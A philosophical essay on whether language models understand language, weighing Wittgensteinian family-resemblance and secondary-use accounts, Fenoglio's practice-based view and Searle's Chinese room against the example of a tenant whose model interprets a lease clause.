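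Gubelmann (2022), in *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks*, gives a more demanding account. He treats understanding a language as a kind of intelligence, and intelligence as a skill marked by flexibility with new inputs and tasks. Someone who has memorized answers or relies on shallow shortcuts lacks this flexibility. A system that understands must be able to learn to adapt by itself, and must perform genuinely linguistic functions about as well as people do. Gubelmann thought that the systems of his time did not yet understand language but came surprisingly close, and that later systems of a similar kind might understand it.

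He reports that by December 2022 models had passed the human baseline by a wide margin on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two sets of tests that include answering questions about a text and recognising what follows from a statement. He warns that these scores don't show that models are equally superior in real conversations. Some people also demand conscious experience or the causal powers of a brain, but he replies that understanding requires no such "almost mysterious ingredient". He acknowledges that many Wittgenstein scholars may disagree, because their conception of understanding includes a kind of normativity that in practice only humans can have.

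Models have changed considerably since then. Sahlgren and Carlsson were writing mainly about systems trained on text, and they agreed that no language model could by itself act in the world. Gubelmann's leading example, the model BERT, had to be trained further for each kind of task. Current models can take on many kinds of task from written instructions, and many also accept images and speech. Developers connect them to tools, so the tenant's model might write her notice and email it to the letting agent. Sahlgren and Carlsson had already suggested that a model trained on words and pictures together has visual understanding of language, and asked what we would say of one that could connect words with actions.

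By their standard, then, current systems show more of the kinds of understanding than the systems of 2021 did, and by Gubelmann's they are more flexible. But Gubelmann requires autonomous learning. A model can adapt to a new task during a conversation, but the numbers in its network normally stay fixed while people are using it, so it's debatable whether this adaptation meets his requirement.

### No member need come first

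If family resemblance justifies saying that a model understands, it justifies saying so in the direct sense, because resemblance holds in both directions and doesn't by itself make one case prior to another. Chess and patience, for example, are both games, and neither is a game because of the other. A child can learn the word "game" from either one and then apply it to the other. A derivative sense would require some further asymmetry between the cases.

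Whether a word's uses share a common element is therefore a separate question from whether one use derives from another, and there are words that fit each of the four combinations of answers.

| | The word applies directly in every case | One use derives from another |
|---|---|---|
| **Common element** | "gold", said of a nugget and a ring | "Spitfire", said of the aircraft and of a scale model with its shape |
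| **No common element** | "game", said of chess, patience and ring-a-ring-a-roses | "healthy", said of a body and a diet |

Sahlgren and Carlsson treat "understands" like "game". Gubelmann, also a Wittgensteinian, treats it more like "gold", since on his view every case of linguistic understanding would have to include flexible competence. Someone who thinks a model's reply deserves the word only because the model learned from people who understand is treating it like "healthy".

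A model's abilities descend from human writing, but that doesn't make "understanding" derivative when we apply it to the model. The word "family" might seem to supply an asymmetry, since descent has a direction and, as the Wittgenstein scholar Hans Sluga has observed, the notion of family resemblance mixes the vocabulary of similarity with that of kinship and descent. But a daughter is as much a member of the family as her mother. Descent concerns only a case's history, while a derivative sense requires that we can't *explain* the word's use in one case without mentioning the other.

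Some members of the family may be more central than others. *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence* (Penco, 2024) connects family resemblance with privileged or ordinary contexts, from which we reach similar contexts by analogy. The ordinary context for "understands" is presumably conversation between people.

Psychologists have found that categories have better and worse examples. In *Family Resemblances*, Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis (1975) took six categories, including furniture, vehicles and fruit, with twenty items in each. Four hundred students listed attributes of the items, with twenty students describing each item. Rosch and Mervis then scored each item by its attributes, giving more weight to those shared by more items in the category. The scores correlated strongly, between 0.84 and 0.94, with people's ratings of how good an example of the category each item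 was. Four of the categories had only one attribute that all twenty items shared, and the other two had none.

These results support Wittgenstein's description of how categories are organised, but they don't give us a derivative sense of "understanding". A car is a better example of a vehicle than a wheelchair is, yet we can explain why a wheelchair is a vehicle without mentioning cars. Similarly, a language model could be an unusual example of something that understands, and the word could still apply to it directly. A poor example can also be a full member of its category. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What Some Concepts Might Not Be*, found that people rate 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, although both are odd. So if people rated a language model a poor example of something that understands, we couldn't conclude that it only partly understands.

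### Where the family ends

If resembling one member is enough to belong to the family of things that understand, then everything belongs, because everything resembles everything else in some respect. A printed guide to tenancy law would belong because, like a solicitor, it can supply the answer to a tenant's question. A thermostat would belong because it resembles a person who feels cold and turns up the heating. Things that resemble the guide or the thermostat would belong too, and, as in Austin's chain of resemblances, the last member may have nothing in common with the first. Membership would therefore not distinguish language models from anything else.

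Defenders can reply that which resemblances matter depends on why we are grouping things. Wittgenstein says that how we group words into kinds depends on "the aim of the classification" and on our own inclination, and he compares this to the different ways of classifying tools or chessmen. The tenant's aim is to find out whether she can leave in June, and to ask again if her circumstances change. For this purpose, the model belongs with a friend who knows about leases rather than with the printed guide, which can't tell her which of her facts matter or notice that she has misread a date.

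This keeps out the guide and the thermostat, but it makes membership depend on the purpose of the grouping. A court that asks who understood the risk of missing the deadline is looking for someone to hold responsible, and for this purpose the friend belongs with the tenant and the model does not. If both groupings are legitimate, the family view doesn't settle whether the model understands. Wittgenstein might not have minded, since he points out that we have no rules ready for a chair that keeps vanishing and reappearing, and that we don't miss them when we use the word "chair". We may have had no rules ready for language models either, but unlike vanishing chairs, they are now common, and people disagree about whether to say they understand.

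Another way to limit the family is to require likeness to human beings. As Penco notes, Wittgenstein remarks that people ascribe thinking only to human beings and to things that are like them. This would be an argument against thinking machines if they were too unlike us. But the philosopher Gerard Casey, whom Penco cites, points out that for the argument to rule such machines out altogether, one would have to add that machines can *never* be sufficiently like human beings. It is difficult to establish this in advance, and "sufficiently" is vague. (Researchers have since measured some of the similarities.)

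The requirement also changes the view it was meant to protect. In a family, likeness to any member could be a reason for including a new case, but the requirement makes human beings the standard for all the others. If this means that we can't explain what it is for a machine to understand without mentioning people, then "understands" has a derivative sense for machines. If it means only that people are the examples we know best, the sense can still be direct.

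### Standing in a shared practice

Some of Wittgenstein's readers would exclude models from the family however closely they resembled us. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that understanding is a status someone has within a shared practice, and that treating it as a property inside a system is a category mistake. A machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice in which others can evaluate and correct what one does. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means undertaking a commitment that others may challenge.

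Fenoglio says that only the people do this in exchanges with a language model. They decide whether the output is correct and bear responsibility for it, and it has no standing until they adopt it. If a friend had told the tenant the wrong date, she could have demanded his reasons and blamed him for the extra rent. She can complain to the model too, but on Fenoglio's account it has made no commitment that it could break.

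He adds that better performance makes no difference, because the requirement concerns a position and not a capability. He says the same of experiments in which models report on their own internal states, with limited and unreliable success. In his view, even conventions that emerge among interacting models count as norms only if humans take them up.

A defender of the family view can answer that Fenoglio has taken one feature of understanding and required it in every case. Accountability matters a great deal when someone signs a contract or gives advice, but much less when a ten-year-old reads her mother's lease and correctly says that they can leave in June. Nobody would hold the child accountable for the date, but she has understood the clause. Accountability without understanding is just as common. A tenant who signs her lease without reading it, for example, is bound by every clause.

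Fenoglio could reply that he means something broader than legal responsibility. Adults correct the child, ask her for reasons and expect her to change her mind, so she already has a place in the practice. That is fair, but the dispute then becomes whether a model can have such a place too, and philosophers have long disagreed about this. Penco recalls that Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, held that a form of life cannot be programmed, while Neumayer suggested in 1986 that our dealings with robots might make them part of our form of life.

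The article *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* locates the missing social element in conversation. A network on its own has no social use of language, but a service that talks with people does, and the service and its users share responsibility for making meaning. Both will make errors, but they need to be able to correct them through dialogue. The tenant might tell the model that her lease began in October, not November, and the model might tell her that an email to the agent is no use if the clause requires a letter to the landlord.

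This shows that correction can go in both directions, but not that both sides are answerable for what they say. A spelling checker, for example, corrects its user without being answerable for the correction. On Fenoglio's account, the model's correction counts for something only because the tenant accepts it. But she must also decide whether to accept a solicitor's correction. The solicitor differs from the model because he has a reputation and a licence to lose, and other people can call him to account.

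Those arrangements could change, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position. But suppose a new law gave the tenant's model a licence it could lose. The next morning, its answers about her lease would be no better, and it would handle the flatmate's dates as before. It would be odd to say that it had begun to understand the clause overnight. Fenoglio could answer that a licence on paper isn't enough, and that the model must also take part in demanding and giving reasons. But then we would have to look at what the model does, and he says no evidence about behaviour can settle the matter.

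## The view that machine understanding is a secondary use, like the pain of dolls

We can ask what people are doing when they say that a model understands, even if neither its performance nor its place in a practice settles whether it does. Children at play say that a doll is in pain without thinking that it is suffering, and they don't need to be taught a new sense of "pain" to do so. Wittgenstein calls this a *secondary use* of the word. Perhaps the tenant used "understood" in the same way. The word would then keep its familiar meaning, but she could apply it to the model only because she already applied it to people. We would learn nothing from her use of it about what understanding is.

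### Likeness to a human being

Wittgenstein comes to dolls through an objection in *Philosophical Investigations* 281, that on his account there could be no pain without pain-behaviour. He replies that only of a living human being, and of what "resembles (behaves like)" one, can we say that it has sensations, sees or is blind, hears or is deaf, is conscious or unconscious. The list includes failures as well as abilities, so a stone isn't blind even though it can't see.

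Schroeder (2018), in *Wittgenstein and His Legacy*, explains why behaviour matters here. A *symptom* of pain is something we have found usually accompanies it, while a *criterion* is evidence of pain because of what the word "pain" means. Moaning and protecting an injured arm are criteria, even though people can fake them or hold them back. Someone who knew pain only from feeling it would not know what it is for another person to be in pain, because he doesn't feel that pain. He needs the connection with behaviour to understand the idea.

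Wittgenstein then says that attributing a sensation to a stone can seem as absurd as attributing one to a number. But when we look at a wriggling fly, the difficulty vanishes and pain "seems able to get a foothold". A corpse, like the stone, seems unable to feel pain. He adds that we react quite differently to the living and the dead.

Earlier, in the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein compares "Could a machine think?" with "Can a machine have toothache?" We would say that a machine can't have toothache, but we don't mean that nobody has come across one that did. He thinks the question about thinking is more like asking whether the number 3 has a colour than like asking, a hundred years earlier, whether a machine could liquefy a gas. Engineers could answer the question about gas by building such a machine.

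Livengood and Sytsma's *Empirical Investigations* suggests that Wittgenstein may be more interested in why the sentence "a machine thinks" puzzles us than in ruling it out. Although his remark sounds like a flat refusal, he says that the sentence *seems* somehow nonsensical. Another remark in the *Blue Book* supports this reading. He says that thinking is essentially operating with signs, which we do with the hand when we write and with the mouth when we speak. By that description, a machine that operates with signs is a much better candidate for thinking than the number 3 is for having a colour.

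In *Philosophical Investigations* 359, Wittgenstein asks whether a machine could think or be in pain, and whether we should call the human body such a machine. He answers that the body "surely comes as close as possible" to being one (quoted in Hauptli 2012, *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*). So the word "machine" alone can't exclude thought. In section 360, he adds that "a machine can't think" is not an empirical statement. We say that something thinks only if it is a human being or like one, though we also say it of dolls, and no doubt of spirits. In section 361, he imagines a chair thinking to itself. Cassou-Noguès, in *Phobic Postcards*, takes the point to be that words like "thoughtful" extend to things that look more or less human, such as dolls, but not to a chair, because we don't know in what circumstances we would say that a chair is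 or isn't thoughtful.

"Thinks" might then apply to a machine in two ways. The machine might be enough like a human being for the word to apply to it directly, as "pain" seems to apply to the fly. Or it might be like a doll. Cassou-Noguès treats the doll as something like a human being, but section 282 sets dolls apart.

Some years before today's chatbots, Livengood and Sytsma asked members of the public Wittgenstein's question of whether a machine could think. Of 65 people asked about a machine, 26.2% said yes, compared with 36.0% of 75 people asked about a computer and 48.2% of 56 asked about a robot. Only the difference between "machine" and "robot" was statistically significant. Yet nearly everyone agreed that computers are machines, and everyone agreed that robots are. Perhaps people associate "robot" with something like a human being, as Wittgenstein would expect. Livengood and Sytsma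 suggest instead that people are more used to saying "robot" or "computer" when talking about intelligence.

### Dolls and toy trains

In section 282, Wittgenstein answers the further objection that even a pot can see and hear in a fairy tale, so these words seem not to require human behaviour. He grants that we say that inanimate things are in pain, for instance when playing with dolls, but he calls this use of the concept secondary. He asks us to imagine people who ascribed pain *only* to inanimate things and pitied only dolls.

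He compares this with children playing trains. They usually know about real trains, but the children of a tribe that had never seen one could learn the game from others and play it without knowing that they were imitating anything. He says the game would not make the same kind of sense to them as it does to us.

Calling children's talk of pain in dolls a secondary use is meant to block an inference from it. According to Marchesin, in *The Philosophical Significance of Secondary Uses of Language in Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy*, nothing about the nature of pain follows from such talk, so it doesn't show that pain is independent of pain-behaviour.

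The comparison with dolls appeals to people who doubt that machines understand. People say that models understand, though a model has no body, no home and no interest in when a lease ends. If this use of the word is secondary, it doesn't show that understanding requires none of these things, just as talk of a doll's pain doesn't show that pain requires no living body. The doubter also needn't claim that a tenant who says a model understands is mistaken, since a child who says that her doll is in pain isn't mistaken either.

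### Fat Wednesday and the yellow vowel

In the second part of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks whether we would rather call Wednesday fat and Tuesday lean, or the other way round. He is decidedly inclined to call Wednesday fat. He also gives the example "For me the vowel *e* is yellow". He says "fat" has a different use here, but he still wants this word, with its familiar meaning.

Marchesin finds three marks of secondary use in these remarks. First, we do not explain a word by its secondary use. We teach someone "yellow" by showing her a lemon or a patch of paint, never by offering the vowel *e* as a sample. Second, only someone who already knows the primary use can use the word in the secondary way. Third, a secondary use cannot be replaced by other words. This separates it from metaphor, which can have the first two features but which a speaker can usually explain in other words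 or avoid. Wittgenstein says he could express what he means about the vowel only by means of the concept of yellow. If he said instead that *e* "corresponds to" yellow, he would no longer be saying what he meant.

The contrast between secondary use and metaphor is not perfectly sharp. Marchesin points out that we can explain "Juliet is the sun" only with more figures of speech, such as "she lights up Romeo's life." We can also hardly avoid speaking of a table's legs, although the phrase began as a metaphor.

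A secondary use is derivative in one respect, because nobody can grasp it except through the primary use. But "fat" has no special explanation when we say it of Wednesday, unlike "healthy" said of a diet. A secondary use doesn't require any similarity either, since Wednesday doesn't resemble a fat man. Some philosophers of art value the idea because it lets them explain why we call a melody plaintive without finding a resemblance between the melody and a person complaining.

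### Four accounts of secondary use

Commentators disagree about what this kind of use amounts to. Cora Diamond's essay "Secondary Sense" contrasts it with metaphor. Matar's *Diamond's Wittgenstein and the Mute Philosopher* reports her example of a metaphor, "man is the cancer of the planet". Someone who says this can explain what he means, perhaps by describing the damage people do to other species, whereas someone who says that Wednesday is fat has no similar explanation to give. Diamond thinks that ethical language works like the Wednesday example. We learn "ought" in connection with particular tasks, as when a builder ought to use a longer screw, and then speak of what a person ought to do regardless of any task.

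Matar objects that this relies on too rigid a division between ordinary language, which describes, and another kind, which can only evoke an attitude. She thinks it leaves philosophers unable to state anything.

Kindi (2009), in *Second Thoughts on Wittgenstein's Secondary Sense*, thinks that Diamond misplaces the contrast with metaphor. She argues that, for Wittgenstein, speakers choose their metaphors but not their secondary uses. A secondary use also can't be translated back into primary terms, because its words already have their primary meaning. She adds calculating in the head and reading silently to the examples of dolls, vowels and weekdays. In all of these cases, something private seems to give the word its meaning, such as an unusual experience of a vowel or a hidden mental process. That would threaten Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word is generally its use. On her reading,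 he answers that the meaning still comes from the use we learned earlier, with coloured objects or with sums done openly, so the secondary use is "parasitic" on the primary one.

Michel ter Hark, whose account Marchesin reports, thinks secondary uses express experiences. For example, someone may say that everything around him feels unreal. He didn't learn "unreal" as the name of a feeling, and he isn't comparing the feeling with anything. Other people understand him because they would find the same word appropriate.

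Marchesin accepts this for some cases but not for all. When the saxophonist Wayne Shorter told a member of his band to put more water in the chords, he was giving an instruction about the sound, not expressing a feeling. A child who says that her doll is in pain is deciding what is true in the game, not expressing an experience. Someone who says "in my dream I knew" that the house was empty doesn't claim to have known anything. Marchesin concludes that no single principle covers these cases. Wittgenstein drew the distinction wherever confusing two uses of a word would cause trouble, and the trouble varied.

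All four still accept that the secondary use depends on the primary one. So if the tenant's use of "understood" is secondary, it is also derivative, whichever of the four is right about what secondary uses do.

### Testing the tenant's remark

A few searches found nobody who has applied the idea of secondary use to AI, and neither Marchesin nor Kindi mentions AI. Others have applied Wittgenstein's nearby remarks to it. *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User* (2024) starts from section 281 and argues that psychological properties go with animal bodies, so an AI system that mastered language would not thereby acquire them. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, asks whether "belief" is appropriate "in its full sense", without caveats. But a word might need caveats because it only partly fits a chatbot, in which case its use need not be secondary.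 The discussion below therefore extends Wittgenstein's idea in a way that neither he nor these commentators proposed.

The argument from animal bodies works better for some words than for others. Livengood and Sytsma report that people are generally unwilling to ascribe pain to a simple metal robot, but become mildly willing if its hands are soft and fleshy. People are generally willing to say that a simple robot *sees*. So people will apply some psychological words to a thing but not others, and a model might have understanding without having toothaches.

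The tenant's remark passes the test about explanation, at least for now. If someone asked her what "understand" means, she would probably talk about people, such as a pupil who can do the exercise without help. But this could change, whereas the vowel *e* could never become a sample of yellow. A parent might tell a child to speak more clearly because the voice assistant hasn't understood her, and the child would learn a little of the word's use from a machine. If enough children learned it this way, machines would be among the examples people use to explain the word.

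To test whether the use of "understand" for machines depends on its use for people, we can adapt Wittgenstein's example and imagine a community that uses the word only for machines. When they say that one machine understands leases and another doesn't, they mean that the first can explain a clause, apply it to new dates and correct a mistake about it. Their word would lack much that ours has, since nobody would complain in a quarrel of not being understood, for example. But it would have an obvious purpose, because they could use it to say which machine to consult. The purpose of pitying only dolls is much harder to see.

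Models learn from human writing, but that is only a fact about their history. The game we play with a toy train depends on there being real trains, whereas a miniature railway that carries visitors round a park would carry them just as well if they had never seen a larger one. The model seems closer to the miniature railway, since it does some of the work for which we consult people who understand leases.

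The tenant's remark least resembles a secondary use in that it can be paraphrased. If her friend asks what she means, she can say that the model worked out when she must give notice, and that it would cope with other dates too. That tells him most of what he wanted to know. She could also have avoided the word "understand" by saying "it got the clause right", so her remark also fails on Kindi's version of the contrast, in which speakers don't choose whether to use a word in a secondary sense.

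A defender could answer that the paraphrase gives only the tenant's evidence for understanding and leaves out the understanding itself. But then the tenant is claiming something about the model beyond its performance, just as she might about a person. Nobody who says a doll is in pain is claiming anything like that. If her use of "understands" is still derivative, it seems closer to calling a diet "healthy", where we can say what we mean in other words.

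### Make-believe and mental arithmetic

The remark isn't make-believe either. A child decides whether her doll's pain is in its arm or its leg, and whether it has stopped, but the tenant can't decide the model's answer about her flatmate's lease. If the answer leaves out the requirement of *written* notice, she will take back her remark. The philosopher Ondřej Beran argues that being able to call a machine "thinking" isn't enough, and that we must also consider what else it makes sense to say of it. He thinks a parrot that recites a story isn't telling one, because it makes no sense to ask the parrot for a summary or for more detail about one episode. It does make sense to ask a model for these things, and the tenant can check what she gets.

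The tenant also acts on her remark by giving notice, whereas no parent calls a doctor for a doll. In section 297 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that pictured steam comes out of a pictured pot, and asks what we should say if someone insists that something must also be boiling in the picture. A critic could call the model's answer pictured steam. But pictured steam has no effects outside the picture, while the model's answer gives the tenant a date on which she can leave.

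These differences count against the comparison with dolls, but not against every kind of secondary use. Calculating in the head is also a secondary use, and it involves no pretence. A shopkeeper who adds up a bill in his head can get it wrong, and his customers pay what he asks. So a secondary use can be as serious and as open to correction as a primary one. We might say that people learn "understand" from people and then apply it to machines, just as they learn "calculate" from sums on paper and then apply it to sums done in the head.

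This comparison is better than the one with the doll, but it doesn't help the doubter, because the shopkeeper really has calculated. If "understood" is secondary only in this way, the model may really have understood, and we could still learn something about understanding from machines. To rule that out, the doubter has to show that the tenant's remark is like the child's, but the two differ when it comes to paraphrase, correction and action.

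Other remarks about chatbots fit the original examples better. Suppose a woman writes to a model about her father's death and says afterwards that it understood her. Her brother suggests she means that its replies were sympathetic and relevant. She says that this isn't what she means, and that no other word will do. If she believes that the model grasped her grief, she is making a claim about it that could be false. But she may only be expressing what the conversation was like for her, as ter Hark thinks people do when they say that everything feels unreal. In that case, her brother can't refute her by finding a mistake in the replies. In a passage that Marchesin quotes, Wittgenstein says that such an expression is a poor fit only if we "take it the wrong way". Her brother would take it the wrong way if he concluded that the model would reliably notice when she was in danger.

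## The view that machines understand only in a manner of speaking

The tenant can easily put her remark about the model in other words, which counted against calling it a secondary use but is what we should expect if it is a figure of speech. Someone who says that her car doesn't want to start can also explain that the engine turns over and won't catch. The best-known defender of this view of machine understanding was the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025). He thought that people who say a computer understands are describing it as though it had a mental state. Such an *as-if attribution* may be useful and harmless, but on his view the computer understands nothing.

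### The door and the adding machine

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, notes that people say a door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell, an adding machine understands how to add but not how to divide, and a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. He doesn't object to this. He thinks we naturally describe tools in the words we use for ourselves because tools extend our own purposes. But he argues that the sense in which a door "understands instructions" from its photocell is not at all the sense in which he understands English.

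Critics had told Searle that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, and that whether someone understands is sometimes a matter for decision. He agrees, and says he understands English well, French less well, German worse still and Chinese not at all. But his argument needs only some clear cases of understanding and some clear cases of its absence, and he counts his car and his adding machine, like himself with Chinese, among the latter. If computer scientists claimed only that their programs understood in the sense that an automatic door does, he would see nothing to discuss. He is arguing against a bolder claim, which he attributes to the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as human beings.

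### The Chinese room

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives badly burned, and he storms out without paying. A reader who is asked whether the man ate the hamburger will infer that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

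Searle imagines doing the program's work himself, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't tell from Japanese. Rules in English tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another questions, and the symbols he hands back "answers". Eventually, to those people, his answers look as good as a native speaker's, and as good as the ones he gives in English to questions about English stories. But he knows that the English stories are about hamburgers, and he produces the Chinese answers only by matching shapes.

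We can set the argument out in this way:

1. A person could carry out any program for answering questions in Chinese without understanding Chinese.
2. So far as running the program goes, a computer has nothing that this person lacks.
3. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for understanding Chinese.

Searle denies only that anything could understand *solely* because it runs the right program. He thinks that machines can think, because he counts brains as machines. He also allows that Martians with a different chemistry, or an artefact with a nervous system like ours, might think.

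To reach his further claim that the computer understands "exactly nothing", Searle also needs the premise that nothing else about the computer could produce understanding. He argues that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, much as photosynthesis depends on a particular chemistry. Schank's program could be run with water pipes, which he assumes are the wrong kind of stuff. He doesn't say which powers of the brain are the right ones.

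He adds that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of understanding to understand. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what understanding is like. In 1948, Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that a person could follow without knowing the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* asks whether someone who followed such instructions in a closed room would know how to play chess. Perhaps not, but an opponent outside who was checkmated would have lost a real game. So a simulated game of chess, unlike a simulated storm, can be the real thing. If understanding a clause consists in being able to explain it, apply it and so on, then understanding is more like chess than rain in this respect.

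### The system and the man inside it

Many people reply that the man is only one part of a system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either.

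John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, rejects this step in his *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He calls the man Mr Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy contends that Jekyll does, as long as the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

It is risky to judge whether a system understands by asking whoever does its work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment in which the philosopher David Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. None of the neurons understands English, so they would wrongly find it implausible that together they produce someone who does.

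Searle has a better answer: the two supposed systems in the man are nothing like each other. The one that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the other knows only that one squiggle follows another. The only reason to credit the second with understanding is that its answers satisfy native speakers, and the dispute is about whether that is enough. This is a fair objection to anyone who insists that the system *must* understand. But the man's ignorance doesn't show that the system fails to understand, unless we assume that it could understand only through him.

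### A thirsty lawn and a French sentence

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way a thought or sentence is about something. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle uses three sentences about thirst to distinguish three ways of ascribing it. In the first, he is thirsty because he has had nothing to drink all day. In the second, his lawn is thirsty because nobody has watered it for a week. In the third, the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty".

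The first sentence ascribes *intrinsic* intentionality. If it is true, the speaker really has a mental state, which includes a desire to drink. The second ascribes no intentionality. The speaker talks as if the lawn were thirsty because it is in a situation in which he would be. The third is literally true, but the French words have their meaning only because French speakers use them as they do. Searle calls this *derived* intentionality. By "intrinsic" he means only that the intentionality is real rather than apparent and doesn't depend on other people's use.

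In the tenant's case, we have to separate the model from its reply. The words on her screen really do mean that she must give notice by the end of April, because English speakers use them that way. Their meaning is derived. Durt, in *From Calculus to Language Game*, makes a similar point about a machine that writes novels, whose products would be mere dots on paper if nobody could read them. He thinks that users often credit a machine with an understanding that they supply themselves. On Searle's view, the model's own understanding is as-if, like the lawn's thirst. (Daniel Dennett replied that human meaning is derived too, since we owe it to natural selection.)

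Derived intentionality, which things such as maps and sentences have, is easy to confuse with a derivative sense, which words have. A map of California gets its meaning from its makers and users, but we can't tell from this whether "represents" has a derivative sense when we apply it to the map.

Searle concedes that as-if attributions are likely to produce new *literal* meanings as the metaphors die. One of his examples is a computer's "memory", which hardly anyone now considers figurative. "Understands" could change in the same way. The tenant's remark would then be literally true in a new sense, although on Searle's view the model would have no more of a mind than before. The new sense would be derivative if one could explain it only through the human sense, but it might later stop being derivative, as the computer sense of "mouse" did.

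So even on Searle's account, the literal use of "understands" doesn't require one inner property. His 1980 paper treats the literal and metaphorical senses of the word as if they were the only possibilities, but his later distinctions allow someone to use it literally without making any claim about a mind.

### Water running downhill

Searle argues that anyone who refuses to separate intrinsic from as-if intentionality must accept that everything has a mind. Everything obeys laws of nature and so behaves with some regularity, and we can describe anything regular as if it were following a rule or pursuing a goal. We can say that a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the earth, or that water running downhill looks for the line of least resistance and calculates the angle of the slope. If being describable in this way were enough for having a mind, the stone and the water would have minds.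 Searle thinks this is absurd and concludes that a thing can fit such a description without having a mind.

Searle quotes a pharmacology article that calls the gastrointestinal tract "a highly intelligent organ" with a "highly developed decision making ability". In his 1980 paper, he discusses McCarthy's claim that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He asks what it would take for a piece of metal on the wall to have real beliefs, which could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. Searle says that a theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats can't explain what distinguishes minds from livers.

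The argument works against anyone who thinks that a possible description is enough. But one can also require, for example, that the description let us predict things we couldn't otherwise predict. Saying that the water seeks something doesn't do this, because we can already predict where it will flow from a contour map and gravity. But if the tenant tells the model that a lease began in February rather than October, someone who thinks of the model as understanding the clause will expect it to say that June is too early to leave, and in practice nobody could work this out by inspecting the numbers in the network. Interpretivists have developed this idea into a theory of belief.

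Searle would answer that a description's usefulness is a fact about us, whereas whether a thing has a mind doesn't depend on what anyone finds useful. Yet the prediction about the lease comes true whatever anyone thinks of the model, so its success is evidence of something about the model, though perhaps not that it has a mind. The water example shows that we have to distinguish things that have minds from things we only describe as if they did, but we need a further argument to group language models with the water.

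### From the door to the language model

The door can do far less than a language model. It has one response to one kind of event, and it can't explain anything, correct a mistake or handle a new case. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) describes a program that lies somewhere between the two. Asked to draw "red circle on the sea", it matches the words against its lists of three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds, which allow only 27 possible pictures. Havlík thinks we are right to say that this program doesn't understand. A system that has learned from many pictures and texts has no such lists, and draws a different circle on a different sea each time.

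One could fill in the steps between these programs, so they may differ in ability only by degree. This doesn't matter to Searle, because the man in the room answers as well as any native speaker and still understands no Chinese. On his view, no improvement in the answers could amount to understanding. He says that he partly understands German, but that the computer understands nothing. The door example shows only that we can't conclude much from the way people talk, so the argument against the model has to rest on the room.

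Still, his explanation of why we talk about doors as we do fits the model less well. Whoever installed the door decided when it should open. The model's developers wanted it to answer questions, but none of them decided what it should say about this tenant's lease. It seems more likely that she says it understood because it did what someone who understood would have done. That is closer to his explanation of why we call a lawn thirsty, which is that it is in a situation where a person would be thirsty.

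But nobody argues about the lawn. If a child asked whether it was suffering, the gardener would say that was only an expression. The tenant might say the same about the model, or she might insist that it really understood. If she insisted, she would be speaking literally, whether or not she was right. Searle would say she was wrong, since he says that the only mistake we can make with as-if attributions is to take them literally. But that implies that some people do take them literally, so his view doesn't establish what every speaker means when she says that a machine understands.

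### What Searle has in English and lacks in Chinese

Late in the 1980 paper, Searle says that "there must be something about me" that makes him understand English, and something corresponding that he lacks in Chinese. Wittgenstein distrusted this kind of "must" and found no single experience of understanding when he went through his list of words. A Wittgensteinian could therefore object that Searle assumes a common element in the human cases and then faults the machine for lacking it. Gubelmann's *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* makes the related objection that Searle demands more than understanding requires.

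The complaint does little to weaken the Chinese room example, because we don't need a common element to say that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. He lacks nearly every ordinary sign of understanding it. He can't summarize the Chinese story he is given or translate a word of it, and if someone passed him a note in Chinese saying that the building was on fire, he would look up the symbols and stay where he was.

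The idea that understanding is a family of cases does more harm to the claim that *no* program could be enough. If it is right, a machine might lack one feature that matters in people and still understand because it has others. Searle could reply that his claim is about causes, and so doesn't depend on how the word's uses are related. He treats "understands" rather like "gold", and expects neuroscientists to discover what produces understanding. They may, but until someone finds the cause, we can't check whether a machine has it.

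Searle later proposed that all mental states share a connection with consciousness. He starts from the fact that we always think of things under some aspects and not others. The tenant may believe that she can leave on 30 June without believing that she can leave on the last day of the ninth month of her lease, although these are the same day. He argues that no facts about her behaviour determine which of these she believes, since we would still have to know what she means by her words. He says that descriptions of her nerve cells don't determine it either. Yet she still has the belief when she is fast asleep, and then it consists only of the state of her nerve cells. He concludes that an unconscious state can be a belief, with its particular aspect, only because it can produce conscious thoughts.

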